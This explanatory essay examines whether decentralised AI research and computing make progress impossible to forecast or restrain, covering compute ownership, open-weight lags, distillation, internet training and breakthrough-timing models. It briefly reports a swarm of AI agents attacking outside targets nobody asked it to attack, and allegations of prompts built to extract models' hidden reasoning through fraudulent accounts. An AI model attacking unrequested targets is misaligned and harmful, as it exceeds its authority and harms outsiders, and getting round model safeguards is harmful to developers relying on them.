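# Is AI progress too decentralised to forecast or check, and can the arrival of superintelligence be predicted?

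## What does it mean to say that AI is too decentralised to forecast or check?

Companies, universities, government laboratories and volunteers in many countries work on artificial intelligence (AI). They build on one another's published methods, and some release finished models that anyone can download. Many people conclude from this that nobody can predict, track, control or stop AI's progress.

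The claim that AI is too decentralised to check can mean that it is too decentralised to monitor or too decentralised to restrain. Monitoring means finding out what AI developers are doing and how far they have got, while restraint means slowing, limiting or stopping them.

The economist Tyler Cowen combined claims about unpredictability and decentralisation in a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argued that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term results of a radical technology, and that nobody at the start of the printing press had any real idea what it would bring. He saw no workable international cooperation on slowing AI down, and concluded that Americans had "designed/tolerated our decentralized society so we could take the plunge". Cowen thought AI's effects on the world were unforeseeable, but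 he was fairly confident about timing, expecting the upheaval "probably pretty soon". He used "decentralized" to describe American society rather than the number of laboratories that can build a leading model. Someone could share all of Cowen's doubts about consequences and still think it possible to estimate when AI will reach a given ability.

### What the forecasts are about

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. Writers use both terms loosely. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, a version of his post for The Free Press, Cowen explained AGI as AI so good that it is "indistinguishable from human intelligence", which tests similarity to humans more than competence.

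Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. That is well above AGI and arguably short of superintelligence. Two people whose forecasts are twenty years apart may therefore disagree only about which level of AI they are forecasting.

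The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, lists the standard drivers of AI progress as more computing power, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and by extension the chips that supply it. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that achieve the same capability with less compute.

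Forecasters often combine compute and algorithmic progress into one number, called effective compute. If C is the compute a developer uses, and A is how many times more compute the methods of some reference year would need to get the same result as today's, then effective compute is E = A × C. Suppose a developer quadruples its chips while researchers find methods that need a third as much compute for the same result. Effective compute grows twelvefold, as if the developer had kept its old methods and bought enough chips to have twelve times as many.

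C comes from data centres, which somebody has to fund and power, while A comes from ideas, which anybody may have. Researchers can count chips, but to estimate A they have to train models with old and new methods and compare how much compute each method needs to reach the same score. Some methods may also yield abilities that the older ones would not reach at any practical scale, and the single number does not capture this.

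### Four things that may or may not be spread out

Decentralisation can mean that many groups do the research, that many people know the methods because researchers publish them, that many organisations own enough chips to train a leading model, or that many people hold copies of trained models. The last happens when a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. AI can be decentralised in some of these ways but not others. For example, thousands of people could read the same papers while only three companies could afford the chips to apply them.

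In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues used their own judgement, not measurements, to rate the inputs and the output of AI training on four properties. Detectability is how easily an outsider can find the input or output, and excludability is how easily anyone can keep others from using it. Quantifiability is how well it can be measured, and supply concentration is how few suppliers provide it.

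| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained models | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute stands out because it is physical. Only one organisation can use a given share of a chip's capacity at a time, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect everyone else. Published methods are much harder to control, because anyone who has downloaded a paper can copy it almost for free, even if the host deletes the original. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Trained models fall between the two. Few organisations can make one, but running a copy takes relatively little compute,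 so once a model has been released or stolen, it is very hard to find out who is running it.

The different claims also depend on different properties. Monitoring depends mostly on detectability and quantifiability, and restraint on excludability. Forecasting needs a measurable quantity with past data, but not the power to exclude anyone. Open-weight models help forecasters because any outsider can test them, though they are the hardest kind of model to withdraw once released.

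### Why one conclusion can hold while another fails

Having many groups do the research makes AI progress impossible to forecast only if their combined efforts produce no regular pattern. That is a factual claim, and it could be false even if nobody can foresee any single group's next result.

Monitoring fails for other reasons, either because outsiders can find no trace of the work or because the people who know about it won't disclose it. Large training runs do leave traces. A data centre the size of several football fields, with the power lines and cooling it needs, is usually visible from above. But as Sastry and colleagues point out, an image of the building does not show which models the chips inside are training or running, and most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. Outsiders need the owner to report what the chips are being used for. A single secret project could therefore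 be harder to monitor than a hundred open ones, contrary to the decentralisation argument.

Restraint by one party fails if another would carry on and nobody can stop them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make an argument of this sort about AI in a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They say AI has no such physical bottleneck, its core techniques are well known, and adversaries can match the leading models within months.

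This conflicts with the table above, where compute scores high on everything, partly because of a real disagreement about how much of a bottleneck chips are and partly because the goals differ. Kapoor and Narayanan are writing about nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous ability from spreading after someone has built it. They regard US export controls on chips as a modest measure that does little for that purpose, because open-weight models trail the frontier by months. Slowing the frontier is a different goal. The short gap between leaders and followers shows how briefly an advantage lasts, but it does not show how fast the followers would move if the leaders slowed down.

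Amodei's two essays of 2026 show that whether AI progress can be forecast and whether it can be checked are separate questions. In January he described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities, so he thought the trend predictable. But he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and thought democracies could only moderate it slightly, by denying chips to autocracies. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had attacked outside targets nobody had asked it to attack. He did not propose to halt training. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-like access, then moves to agreed limits among companies in democratic countries and, as far as possible,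 with authoritarian governments.

A company can take the first step, monitoring, by itself, but the limits need rivals to agree. Events in the days after the essay fit this distinction. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, as did Elon Musk. But according to *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, the only concrete measure at Anthropic and OpenAI by 14 September was to let independent observers verify their safety work from inside. No company was willing to slow down by itself.

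August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, accepts that slowing the AI race may be impossible but still sees a path to oversight that does not depend on the industry's permission. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it, and in July they proposed delaying it until 2040.

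Governments could restrain AI progress even if they can't forecast it. A government that can limit how many chips a developer uses does not need to know when those chips would have produced a superintelligence.

### Vinge's two arguments

Two much older arguments lie behind most of this. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, set them out in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. By "the Singularity" Vinge meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress and the old models of the future stop working. He took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since this includes designing machines, an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence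 explosion" to follow.

Vinge expected the runaway process leading to superintelligence to go faster than any earlier technical revolution, because it feeds on itself, and he thought the event that sets it off "will likely be unexpected", perhaps even to the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they were only tweaking some parameters. This argument has little to do with decentralisation, since one laboratory working alone would be just as surprised if a small change to its machine had a huge effect. Vinge brings in large numbers of machines only in an aside, where he says that if networks were widespread enough, all our devices together might seem to have woken at once.

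Vinge also argued that bans would not work. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so laws or customs against such advances only ensure that "someone else will get them first". Amodei argued nearly the same in January, saying that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so almost as fast, and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

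This argument needs only two developers, such as two superpowers that distrust each other. It requires that whoever builds the machine gets the gain, that a rival is capable of building it, and that neither side can bind the other. Those who favour verified agreements dispute the last condition. Adding a thousand small groups without the means to train a leading model would not strengthen the argument.

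Saying that AI will come whatever governments do is a bold forecast, because it means claiming to know where the field is going. Anyone who says that AI is both unpredictable and unstoppable therefore needs to explain which part is unpredictable.

### Trends, events and dates

Vinge based his forecast on progress in computer hardware, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This 25-year window seems hard to reconcile with the idea that the event could be so unexpected that its own makers miss it.

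The two claims can both be true, just as a geologist may be confident that a fault will slip this century without knowing the day. But they are in tension because they assume different limits on AI progress. The hardware trend gives a date if hardware is the limit, but at best an earliest plausible date if progress depends on some lucky adjustment to the software. Vinge expected the software to take many false starts, and so to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

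Forecasting a trend means predicting how a measured quantity, such as compute, will grow, while forecasting an event means predicting whether a threshold, such as AGI, will ever be crossed. Predicting when the event will happen requires both forecasts, plus knowledge of where on the trend the threshold lies. If a quantity is now x on a logarithmic scale, rises by g a year, and has to reach x*, the wait is (x* − x) / g years. The trend can be used to estimate g, but not the threshold x*.

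Figures in Vinge's paper show how much a forecast can depend on estimates of the brain's computing power, even when hardware improves at a steady rate. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could have left the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If, for illustration, computing power doubles every 18 months, or grows about tenfold in five years, closing the first gap takes 15 years and closing the second takes 50, which gives dates of 2007 and 2042. (In the latter case Vinge thought the hardware curve would flatten first and the Singularity might never come.) If computing power grew tenfold a year, the two dates would be seven years apart instead of 35.

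For this reason, a timeline, meaning a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, is best given as a probability distribution over dates. If F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by year t, the median is the year at which F reaches one half. Headlines often report only the median. Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 2035. One puts 10 percent on arrival by 2033 and 90 percent by 2037, while the other puts 10 percent on arrival by 2029 and 90 percent by 2070. A government that wants to be ready for a one-in-ten risk has four years less under the second forecast, though the headline is the same. Unlike a single year, a distribution can also allow for the possibility that the event never happens, because F can level off below 100 percent.

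Most famous predictions give only one or two points on the curve. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, which puts F(2000) above one half but gives no values for 1980 or 2050. No such machine was built by the end of the century. Vinge's window, which is still open, gives an early point and a late one, but "surprised" might mean one chance in ten or one in a hundred. In January 2026, Amodei wrote of a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few, but gave no numerical probabilities.

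## How decentralised are AI research and computing in practice?

Computing power is the most concentrated input to AI progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All five are American, so US companies own at least that share, wherever the chips are. The figure is approximate because Epoch cannot trace every owner. Epoch reports that Google owns the most, thanks to the chips it designs for itself.

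### Who uses the chips

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them to build leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five frontier developers (organisations that train the most capable models of the day) use. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic.

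| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute was 10 or 15 percent, and Epoch AI thinks the five leaders together probably used less than half. A rich newcomer could in principle have rented some of the rest. That may get harder, because the leaders' compute is growing faster than the total supply. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

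Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings.

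Very few organisations can afford computing on this scale. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch also finds that the big American cloud companies' data centre construction is larger than either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme was at its peak.

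Figures for the cost of a single frontier model vary enormously and don't all measure the same thing. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, says the all-in cost "reaches into the billions", without giving a breakdown. The well-known figure of $5.6 million from the Chinese company DeepSeek covers one final training run and leaves out the research and failed experiments that came before it. At OpenAI, and at the other developers Epoch has looked at, experiments use more compute than final runs do. The all-in cost is therefore a better guide to how many groups could build a frontier model from scratch.

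The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the AI chips used outside China, and nearly all of them depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. For its most advanced chips, TSMC needs machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Output can still grow very quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped chips with the computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100s, more than OpenAI was using in total nine months earlier.

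### Who does the research

Research looks far more decentralised, at least by volume. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received more than 21,000 paper submissions in 2025. Epoch found more than a hundred papers on the narrow subject of training models over the internet.

But finding out whether an idea works at scale takes compute. A university group can show that a new training method helps a small model, but it usually can't afford to test the method on a model thousands of times larger, where some methods stop helping. Other methods help more as training runs grow, which favours whoever has the most chips. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI argues that this is partly why the most notable advances, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

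A small group may well have the next important idea, though a large company will probably be the first to apply it at full scale. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from Google, but in 2017 its inventors trained their best version in three and a half days on eight chips, which plenty of groups could have afforded. DeepSeek, with much less compute than its American rivals, has produced methods that others now use. A shortage of chips gives a developer good reason to take risks on ideas that would save compute.

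The leading companies also tell outsiders less about their methods than they used to. Epoch's table of models gives a hint of this. Epoch AI lists an estimate of training compute for several Chinese open-weight models, and is confident of the one for DeepSeek-R1. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is "speculative", and for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 it has none. The secrecy isn't complete. Google DeepMind and Meta, for instance, have published a good deal on how to train a model across distant sites. (What companies keep to themselves, and how much it matters to forecasters, is a subject of its own.)

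Secret methods also leak. Researchers talk to each other and change employers, and rivals who know that something is possible have a better idea of where to look. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Knowledge also flows from poorer developers to richer ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models.

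### How far open-weight models trail

Trained models spread much more widely than the means of making them. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

Epoch AI also gives the gap as eight points on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. It reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months rather than four. The mismatch most likely arises because the frontier rises in jumps, whenever somebody releases a better model. A lag in months therefore depends heavily on which releases one compares, and "four months" is a rough figure.

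The lag also depends on the ability being measured. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyberattack skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag by testing models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

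A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability when the leaders are improving fast. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber tasks. Two closed models had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen two months before GLM-5.2 came out.

Published tests probably make developers who are behind look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a test whose questions they have seen, deliberately or not. This is also a reason to be careful about concluding that the American lead was vanishing in 2026. In May, Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber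 capabilities. Ten weeks later, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Amodei could still have been right about cyber capabilities.

Many open-weight models are too large for a home computer, so frontier abilities take longer to reach ordinary users' own machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of six to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. The estimate is also more than a year old, and it provides little evidence on whether models on a home computer can handle the long, many-step tasks that the best models of late 2026 can.

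### Learning from a stronger model

One way to catch up is distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train an Alibaba model. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes the case.

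Distillation can work very well on narrow skills. DeepSeek trained a set of smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, while R1 uses 37 billion at a time. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 97 percent and the smallest model scored 84 percent. But the smallest model kept little of R1's scientific knowledge. It scored 34 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 72 percent and random guessing would get about 25.

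In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists alleged methods including fraudulent accounts, resellers that remove customer information, and prompts designed to extract a model's hidden reasoning. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure left out the cost of the data it had obtained this way. CyberScoop quoted them as saying that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They said only that the Chinese state was likely aware of it.

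A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials had already responded to the underlying complaint in July, when they met American officials in Chengdu. They said that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

Much of the American industry agrees that distillation is standard. In July 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter supporting open-weight models. The letter also called distillation legitimate and widely used, according to The State of AI. Its signatories wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful copying rather than broad restrictions. By August the letter had 235 signatories, with OpenAI among the later ones (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). In February, OpenAI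 had complained to Congress about DeepSeek's distillation (Caixin Global, 2026). These positions are consistent, because a company can use distillation itself and still object when a competitor uses it on the company's product in breach of the terms of service. The dispute is therefore about access and permission rather than whether distillation is legitimate.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Epoch AI looked at the technical evidence, which it called patchy, and guessed that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. That would shrink a tenfold disadvantage in compute without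 removing it. A distilled model also still needs its own trial-and-error training to become good at reasoning, which takes chips and expertise. If Epoch is roughly right, both accounts are partly correct, because distillation saves a lot of compute but still leaves developers with most of the work.

Distillation spreads abilities but doesn't create independent sources of progress, because a developer that relies on it needs someone else to build a stronger model first and let people use it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that depending on distillation too much could stifle original work. If the leaders kept their best models private, the developers that rely on it most would slow down.

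### Catching up with a fixed target and a moving one

Followers gain on any fixed level of ability because the cost of reaching it keeps falling. Chips get cheaper for the same performance, researchers find better methods, and the methods spread. Suppose a capability costs C dollars to train today, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. A group with a budget of B dollars has to wait

t = log(C / B) / log(r) years.

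If a capability costs $1 billion to build today and the cost falls threefold a year, it drops below $1 million after 6.3 years. If the cost falls tenfold a year, this takes three years. A company with $100 million to spend would wait just over two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate. At either rate, a modest university laboratory could build within a decade what only a giant company can build today, provided that the decline continues and the laboratory learns the methods.

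Nobody knows the right value of r for training with any precision. The evidence on the price of running models is better. Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. The drop can be steeper in particular cases. In AISI's hacking tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. Some of that difference may reflect how much each company chooses to charge.

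Meanwhile the leaders keep advancing, because they benefit from the same better methods and spend more as well. If a leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, which Epoch gives as the recent trend, and better methods triple the value of each unit of compute each year, its effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A follower with the same methods and growth rate but a tenth of the compute is then log(10) / log(15) = 0.85 years behind, or about ten months. If distillation cuts the disadvantage from tenfold to threefold, the lag falls to about five months.

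That is close to the lag Epoch AI measures, although with inputs this rough the match could be luck. The calculation shows how a follower can reach every level the leader has reached, usually within a year, without ever getting closer to the leader. It also shows that a university with a flat budget, which gains only from better methods and cheaper chips, falls further behind each year as the leaders' budgets grow. If AI systems start doing much of the research, whoever can run the most of them may pull away from everyone else. Epoch AI treats this as an uncertainty that could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

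### Training over the internet

Computing would become decentralised if thousands of people could pool their chips over the internet and train a frontier model together. The main obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training, chips exchange updates to the model over very fast cables after every small batch of data. Training a model as large as DeepSeek's V3 this way would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

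Researchers have found ways around much of this. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing its accumulated changes, which cuts communication 500-fold with only a small loss in quality. Participants can also round off the numbers they send, or send only the most important ones. But the loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and by a simple extrapolation, a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a centralised one.

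By late 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used roughly a thousand times less compute than the largest frontier runs. In *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a more recent internet run, Covenant-72B. About 20 participants with eight chips each, or about 160 chips in all, trained a model that Clark says people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

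AI training runs conducted over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen, because it is hard to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. A network with as much hardware as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion worth, could manage a frontier run by the standards of late 2025. But Bitcoin pays its participants directly, and nobody has shown that open AI training can do the same on that scale. Epoch expects internet runs to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade, though they may grow 30- to 3,000-fold. Even runs behind the frontier would matter for oversight that relies on training taking place in large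 data centres.

### An ecosystem instead of a single firm

In many accounts of the path to superintelligence, one company pulls ahead. In AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, a fictional American developer automates its own research and gets far ahead of its rivals, and only the US government can stop it. Some critics think this picture leaves out the economics, and that advanced AI will come from an ecosystem of investors, chip suppliers, cloud companies and business customers.

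Part of their argument is that chip owners and investors have power over a leading developer that rents its chips and loses money, because it has to keep them happy. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, Microsoft's backing helped him return within days. The rental figures fit this argument well, since Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others own nearly all the hardware on which OpenAI and Anthropic depend.

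The critics also argue that developers depend on other firms for revenue. A powerful model is not much use to a hospital or a bank until somebody adapts it to how the organisation works, and this takes many companies with specialised knowledge. A developer that needs this revenue has to use compute to serve customers, which leaves less for research. There is some evidence for this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, whereas research had the larger share in 2024.

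These are good reasons to doubt that a leading company can act entirely alone, but weaker reasons to think that AI development is decentralised. A cloud company doesn't share in the research just by renting out chips, and the partners with real leverage are mostly the same few companies that own most of the world's AI compute. The need for money hasn't slowed the leaders much so far either. Anthropic's spending on compute, for example, has been growing about fourfold a year. The critics accept that the economic ties would weaken once a company had superintelligence, so their argument is mainly about the years before that.

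A more radical version of the ecosystem view is that superintelligence will come from swarms of existing models that experiment and improve on one another's work, rather than from ever larger training runs. If so, the spread of open-weight models matters more than who can afford to train them, because thousands of groups could try this approach. But a swarm also needs chips, and a group that can rent a few hundred would be competing with companies that have a million or more.

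## Does spreading research over many groups make progress harder to predict?

A car insurer cannot tell which customers will crash next year, but it can predict the total cost of their claims fairly well, and its predictions usually improve as it signs up more customers. If AI research works the same way, spreading it over more groups should make progress easier to forecast. That depends mostly on whether AI advances through many small gains or a few big ones.

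### When many small advances add up

Suppose a year's progress is the sum of n independent advances. Each adds m on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of s. The expected total is n × m, but because good and bad luck partly cancel, the standard deviation of the total is only s × √n. In proportion to the total, the scatter is

(s × √n) / (n × m) = (s / m) / √n.

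The total of 100 similar advances therefore scatters a tenth as much, relative to its size, as a single advance does.

Gains in training efficiency multiply, so their logarithms add. Suppose a year brings 100 improvements, each raising efficiency by 1 percent, give or take one percentage point. The combined gain will usually be between 2.5-fold and threefold. If the whole year's progress depended on one improvement with the same relative uncertainty, the usual range would run from no gain to more than sevenfold. Forecasters can predict the combined gain from the 100 improvements without knowing which ones will work. This kind of averaging may also help explain why the costs of some technologies fall so steadily.

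Luck cancels like this only if the advances are independent. If the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the scatter of n advances compared with that of one is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With a correlation of just 0.1, 100 advances scatter a third as much as one, instead of the tenth expected if they were independent, and a million scatter almost as much as 100. Most AI groups train Transformers on chips from one manufacturer, and many depend on the same investment boom. A war over Taiwan or a crash in AI shares would therefore hurt them all at once, and having thousands more groups wouldn't protect a forecast against that.

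### Discoveries made more than once

The history of science suggests that progress rarely depends on particular geniuses, which removes another obstacle to forecasting. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person made independently at about the same time. For instance, two astronomers predicted the existence of Neptune in 1846. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly adds that different chemists worked out how to liquefy oxygen within about a month of each other.

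Another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), arguing that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He thought that only the discoveries made once needed a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts one of his examples, Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until others made them again. According to the London Review of Books, Merton also thought that scientists' worries about priority supported his view. They hurry because they expect somebody else to make the same discovery soon, so many discoveries that appear to have been made only once may be cases where a second researcher heard about the first discovery and stopped.

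Ogburn and Thomas went looking for multiple discoveries, so their list can't show how common these are. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) systematically analysed more than 40 million journal articles, counting a multiple discovery when several papers independently displaced the same earlier work. Their results support Merton's main claim but not his mathematical model, in which repeat discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, as they would by pure chance. If researchers made each possible discovery once on average, for example, this model predicts that 37 percent of possible discoveries would never be made, 37 percent would be made once and 26 percent would be made two or more times. Li and colleagues found a long tail instead, probably because some advances are much easier to find than others, and very few people may be able to find the hard ones.

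If Merton is broadly right, removing one researcher or one company would seldom delay an advance for long, but we still couldn't predict when the advance would come. Ogburn and Thomas thought inventions were inevitable only once the preconditions were in place, and that nobody could know beforehand what they would be. The philosopher Karl Popper later made a similar argument, that nobody can predict future knowledge.

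### Waiting for the first success

Superintelligence may depend on a breakthrough that only has to happen once. If so, the important quantity is the time until the first group succeeds.

Suppose each of N groups has a small probability h of making the breakthrough in any year, however long it has been trying, and the groups succeed or fail independently. The expected wait and its standard deviation are then both about 1/(N × h) years. If h is 1 percent, the results are as follows:

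| | One group | 50 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wait | 100 years | 2 years |
| Standard deviation | 100 years | 2 years |
| 90 percent range | 5 to 300 years | 5 weeks to 6 years |
| Chance that a given group is first | 100 percent | 2 percent |

With 50 groups, a forecaster can be fairly sure that the breakthrough will come within six years but has almost no idea which group will make it. If there is only one group, the forecaster knows who will make it, but the date could be centuries away. Forecasters might therefore be able to estimate when the next big idea in AI will come, even though people may well be right that nobody knows where it will come from.

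Adding research groups shortens the expected wait for a breakthrough and its standard deviation by the same factor, so the uncertainty stays the same in proportion to the wait. Needing several breakthroughs in a row reduces the proportional uncertainty, because fast and slow steps partly offset each other. If AI needs k successive breakthroughs and each takes two years on average, the expected wait is 2k years, with a standard deviation of 2√k years. Four breakthroughs would take eight years, give or take four.

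### A doubt that all the groups share

These figures depend on knowing h, and nobody knows it for superintelligence. Suppose each group's annual chance might equally well be 1 percent or 0.01 percent. The expected wait is then 2 or 200 years with 50 groups, and ten weeks or 20 years with 500. The two answers still differ by a factor of a hundred, because the uncertainty is about how hard the problem is, which is the same for every group.

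This uncertainty also makes forecasts hard to compare. With 50 groups and even odds between the two cases, the mean wait is 101 years but the median is about seven. Two forecasters with the same beliefs could seem to disagree by more than 90 years because one reports the mean and the other the median.

Having more groups makes it easier to find out how hard the problem is. If 50 groups all failed for ten years, the probability of the optimistic case would fall from 50 percent to less than 1 percent, whereas ten years of failure by a single group would lower it only to 48 percent. But the groups have to try different approaches. If all 50 follow one that turns out to be a dead end, their failure is poor evidence about the alternatives.

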